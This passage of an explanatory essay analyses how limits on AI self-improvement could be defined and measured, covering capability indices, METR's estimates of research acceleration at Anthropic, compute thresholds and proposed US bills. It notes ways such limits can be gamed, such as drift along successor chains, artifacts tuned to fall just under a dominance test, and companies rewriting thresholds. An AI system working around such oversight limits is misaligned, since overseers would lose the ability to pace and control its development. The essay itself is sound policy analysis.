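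Small undetected increases can also accumulate along the chain. If the test can't detect a 5% difference, each generation could be 5% stronger than its parent and still pass. After 15 generations, the artifacts could be about twice as strong as the original builder (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Comparing every descendant with the original prevents this drift, but it doesn't limit the number of copies.

### The best system available

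Under this rule, developers may catch up with the leader but not overtake it. The limit rises for everyone whenever a developer not bound by the rule, perhaps in another country, releases something stronger.

The rule also has to define "available". Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes "Model 2", an unreleased model that the company uses internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, calls it probably the best model in the world. Model 2 may already exceed the limit if only public systems count, but outsiders can't check what the limit is if private ones count too.

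Mowshowitz approves of the report covering both absolute risk and *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds given that other companies' models exist. Marginal risk uses the best available system as its reference point and can be misleading on its own. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, because the other four are already available.

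### Skilled humans

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The fixed date is useful because otherwise OpenAI would compare each new model with people who already used the previous one, and a long series of small improvements might never reach the threshold.

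A model that reaches High requires stricter security controls. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework is still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still lists evaluations for the High threshold.

Anthropic used a different human reference point in February 2026, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. Models were scoring too high on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found, among other problems, that the lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance" of replacement within three months, so all 16 could have put the chance at 49% and still chosen it. Five employees also gave other answers at first, and Anthropic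 contacted them to clarify. METR thought such follow-up could push answers towards lower risk.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

METR also objected to treating full replacement as the danger point. An AI that wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results could speed up progress enormously, even if people still chose the direction of the research and it was therefore not fully automated. Similarly, Agent C could do everything a warehouse planner does except approve the final schedule, and a rule that banned only full replacements would allow it.

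### Ranking the warehouse artifacts

All these comparisons assume that an evaluator can tell which of two systems is stronger. The table gives scores from 0 to 10 for the three warehouse artifacts and X, the firm's existing software. The scores are invented but fit the earlier descriptions. Goal-directedness here means pursuing low overtime over a whole month.

| System | Search power | Generality | Goal-directedness |
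|---|---|---|---|
| A, the rule list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X, the existing software | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B, the tree search | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| C, the agent | 5 | 8 | 7 |

A comes last on every measure, so it is weaker than the rest. But B beats C on search power and C beats B on the other two measures, so neither is stronger overall. "Stronger" is therefore a *partial order*, meaning it ranks only some pairs, and a limit needs a rule for unranked pairs like B and C.

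#### Dominance

One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B dominates X, but C doesn't because its schedules are slightly worse than X's. A rule against artifacts that dominate the existing software would ban B and allow C, although C can do far more besides scheduling. A builder could also make any artifact comply with this rule by making it slightly worse than the existing software at one thing.

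Dominance also fails along a chain of successors. Suppose a builder scores 5, 5 and 5 on three measures. It makes an artifact that scores 9, 4 and 5, which doesn't dominate the builder because 4 is less than 5. That artifact makes a second one that scores 8, 9 and 9, which doesn't dominate the first because 8 is less than 9. Both steps obey the rule that an artifact must not dominate its builder, yet the second artifact beats the original builder on every measure.

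#### Weighted sums

Adding up the scores ranks every system. With equal weights, C has 20 points, B has 14, X has 11 and A has 3. But if search power gets more than 5/9 of the weight and the other two measures share the rest equally, B moves ahead of C.

The units matter as much as the weights. If the evaluator raises B's search score from 9 to 20, the order within each column stays the same, but B's total rises to 25 and overtakes C's. Search power might be measured in bits or hours of overtime and goal-directedness in nats, so someone has to decide how many units of one are worth one unit of the other.

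#### Separate limits

A regulator can avoid this conversion by setting a limit on each measure, such as 10 for search power and 5 for each of the other two. These limits allow B and forbid C. OpenAI similarly sets separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model that crosses one threshold requires that category's safeguards, so nobody has to compare its skill at hacking with its skill at biology.

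Separate limits ignore how scores combine, though. An artifact that scores 10, 5 and 5 passes, although it may be more dangerous than one that fails with scores of 2, 6 and 1. A *conditional* limit could address this by restricting search power only in artifacts that are also fairly general or goal-directed, which would exempt most route planners. Narrow but dangerous programs, such as one that only designs poisons, would need their own limit.

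For a rule on artifacts, separate limits with a few conditions seem better than a single total. They require more tests, but people can argue about each number on its own, and low scores on some measures can't offset a high score on another.

### How a composite index works

AI companies and researchers combine many measures into a single score. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has a version called the AECI that also uses internal benchmarks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI now has one too, the OECI.

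As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the score comes from *item response theory*, a method best known from school testing. It estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. In its usual form, it predicts that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer looks for the values of C, D and k that best reproduce all the known results. Suppose a benchmark has D = 150 and k = 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%.

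Models can be compared without all being run on the same tests. If an old model was run on an easy test and a medium one, and a new model was run on the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links their scores. This is very useful when progress is fast, because no single benchmark stays informative for long.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a proper scale, one on which each extra point represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. The index partly meets this standard, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But equal proportional increases in the odds need not be equal increases in usefulness or danger. This matters because any claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a point near the top of the scale is worth as much as one lower down.

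Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures research capability by cost instead:

x = sum over tasks of (weight × ln(old cost / new cost))

Suppose two tasks have equal weight. The cost of producing a good schedule falls from $100 to $25, and the cost of negotiating a delivery slot stays at $50. Then x = 0.5 × ln 4 + 0.5 × ln 1 = 0.69. Dollars give this index a clearer unit than benchmark scores do, but someone still has to choose the weights, and a task that was impossible before has no old cost to compare with. Burtsev calls x a local measure of research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence.

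An average can also hide the ability that matters most. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic had not given Model 2 broad general skills, because it was intended for internal work. Under a limit based on the index, Model 2 would count as a small step, although it is a much bigger step in the ability to build more AI.

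### The past trend

Anthropic tracks both the level and the slope of the AECI, because a steeper slope could mean that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the earlier pace.

The slope depends on where the new trend starts. In the index Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the new trend began with Opus 4.5. If it began with Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of more than four, but this later start left only two months of data.

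Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
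|---|---|
| AECI, main calculation | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable calculations | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the AECI estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

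Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

#### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than double. In the private version, Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, but its confidence interval includes 2, so that figure alone can't settle whether the speedup passed a threshold of 2.

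In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying she thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

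The answer also depends on whether the rule counts all acceleration or only the part that AI causes. METR roughly guesses that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 1), which is below the threshold. METR's uncertainty is much larger than this difference, but a legal limit would have to specify which figure to use.

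Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic changed the wording of several in its August report. He expects AI companies to adjust or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

#### A moving baseline

The past trend is not a stable reference point, because most of METR's baseline period came after an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason step by step. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, about when METR's baseline starts. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's recent pace is about 3.6 times the general pace before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9), though the estimates use different indices.

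A rule that kept updating its baseline would permit this kind of growth indefinitely. If it allowed any increase short of doubling every two years, the pace could increase almost eightfold in six years without violating the rule.

OpenAI avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at the pace of progress in 2024. A model reaches its Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of such an improvement. At that threshold, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A sustained doubling of the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

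The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the fivefold test would trigger only after about three years' worth of progress. That figure assumes that "several months" means about seven. If it meant three, the test would trigger after 15 months' worth. This difference supports the essay's other complaint, that OpenAI defines neither "several months" nor "generational improvement". The essay proposes halting instead when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has reached two months. That threshold would be clearer, but testing for it would require tasks that take people months to complete.

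#### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A fast pace doesn't show that AI improvements are feeding on themselves. Burtsev separates the two with a *recursive reproduction number*:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of this gain that carries over to new systems, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Suppose a = 3 and χ = 0.5. If σ = 1, R = 1.5, and the effect of a small improvement grows with each development cycle. If σ = 2, R = 0.75, and the effect shrinks with each cycle.

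In this model, buying more chips or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing R. A company could therefore exceed a limit on its pace without any self-amplification. Another company could have an R just above 1 and improve too slowly at first for anyone to notice. A limit on pace is still useful, since rapid progress is hard to oversee whatever causes it, but testing for self-improvement requires measurements across successive generations, like those for lineages of coding agents.

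Limits on individual companies can miss self-amplification too. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains just as much from the other's. Together they have an R of 1.2, so they are self-amplifying even though neither would be alone. Burtsev's model is theoretical, and he notes that current evaluations don't identify how a gain in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

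### Training compute as a proxy

Because capabilities are hard to measure, laws often use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on prompts or harnesses. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed limit on training operations allows stronger models as training methods improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every six months, then in two years a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would match one that needs 16 times as many today, or 1.6 × 10²⁷.

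A compute limit would also have given little warning of the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges a similar risk, that new development methods could make its proposed agreement less effective.

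Compute is an even worse proxy for what an AI builds. Program B needs no training, and improving agent C's harness doesn't change its training compute. A PostTrainBench job gives the builder ten hours on one H100 chip, which allows at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a millionth of 10²⁶, but the job can turn a base model that answers almost no questions into a useful one.

Large training runs still deserve attention, because more training usually improves many abilities at once. A compute threshold is better for deciding which models to test than for measuring how strong they are.

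### A legal definition

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

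The first definition compares an artifact with humans and also requires generality, so it wouldn't cover program B. It also accounts for improvements that somebody could make to an artifact after a test. But the summary doesn't specify whether the humans are average people or experts, how many domains make a broad range, or how much work counts as an easy modification. Whether agent C meets the definition might depend on its harness.

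The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and makes it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

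The article argues that this would outlaw today's leading models, because the sponsors have said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is reasonable. "Greatly accelerate" implies a comparison, but the quoted wording doesn't give a baseline year or an amount, and "automate" doesn't imply a comparison at all. A short script that tries a hundred learning rates overnight automates a small part of AI research, and engineers have used such scripts for years. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rewrites coding agents, automates much more of it, but the quoted wording doesn't distinguish it from the script.

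The bill could close this gap by stating which research tasks count, what share of them a system must complete without help, and which year's researchers to compare it with. Precision is important because people who violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would collect measurements before anyone sets a limit. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have the federal government track AI self-improvement and give the National Institute of Standards and Technology more visibility into these capabilities as they develop. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Monitoring could supply the public baseline that a limit on pace would need, though it would not restrict anything by itself.
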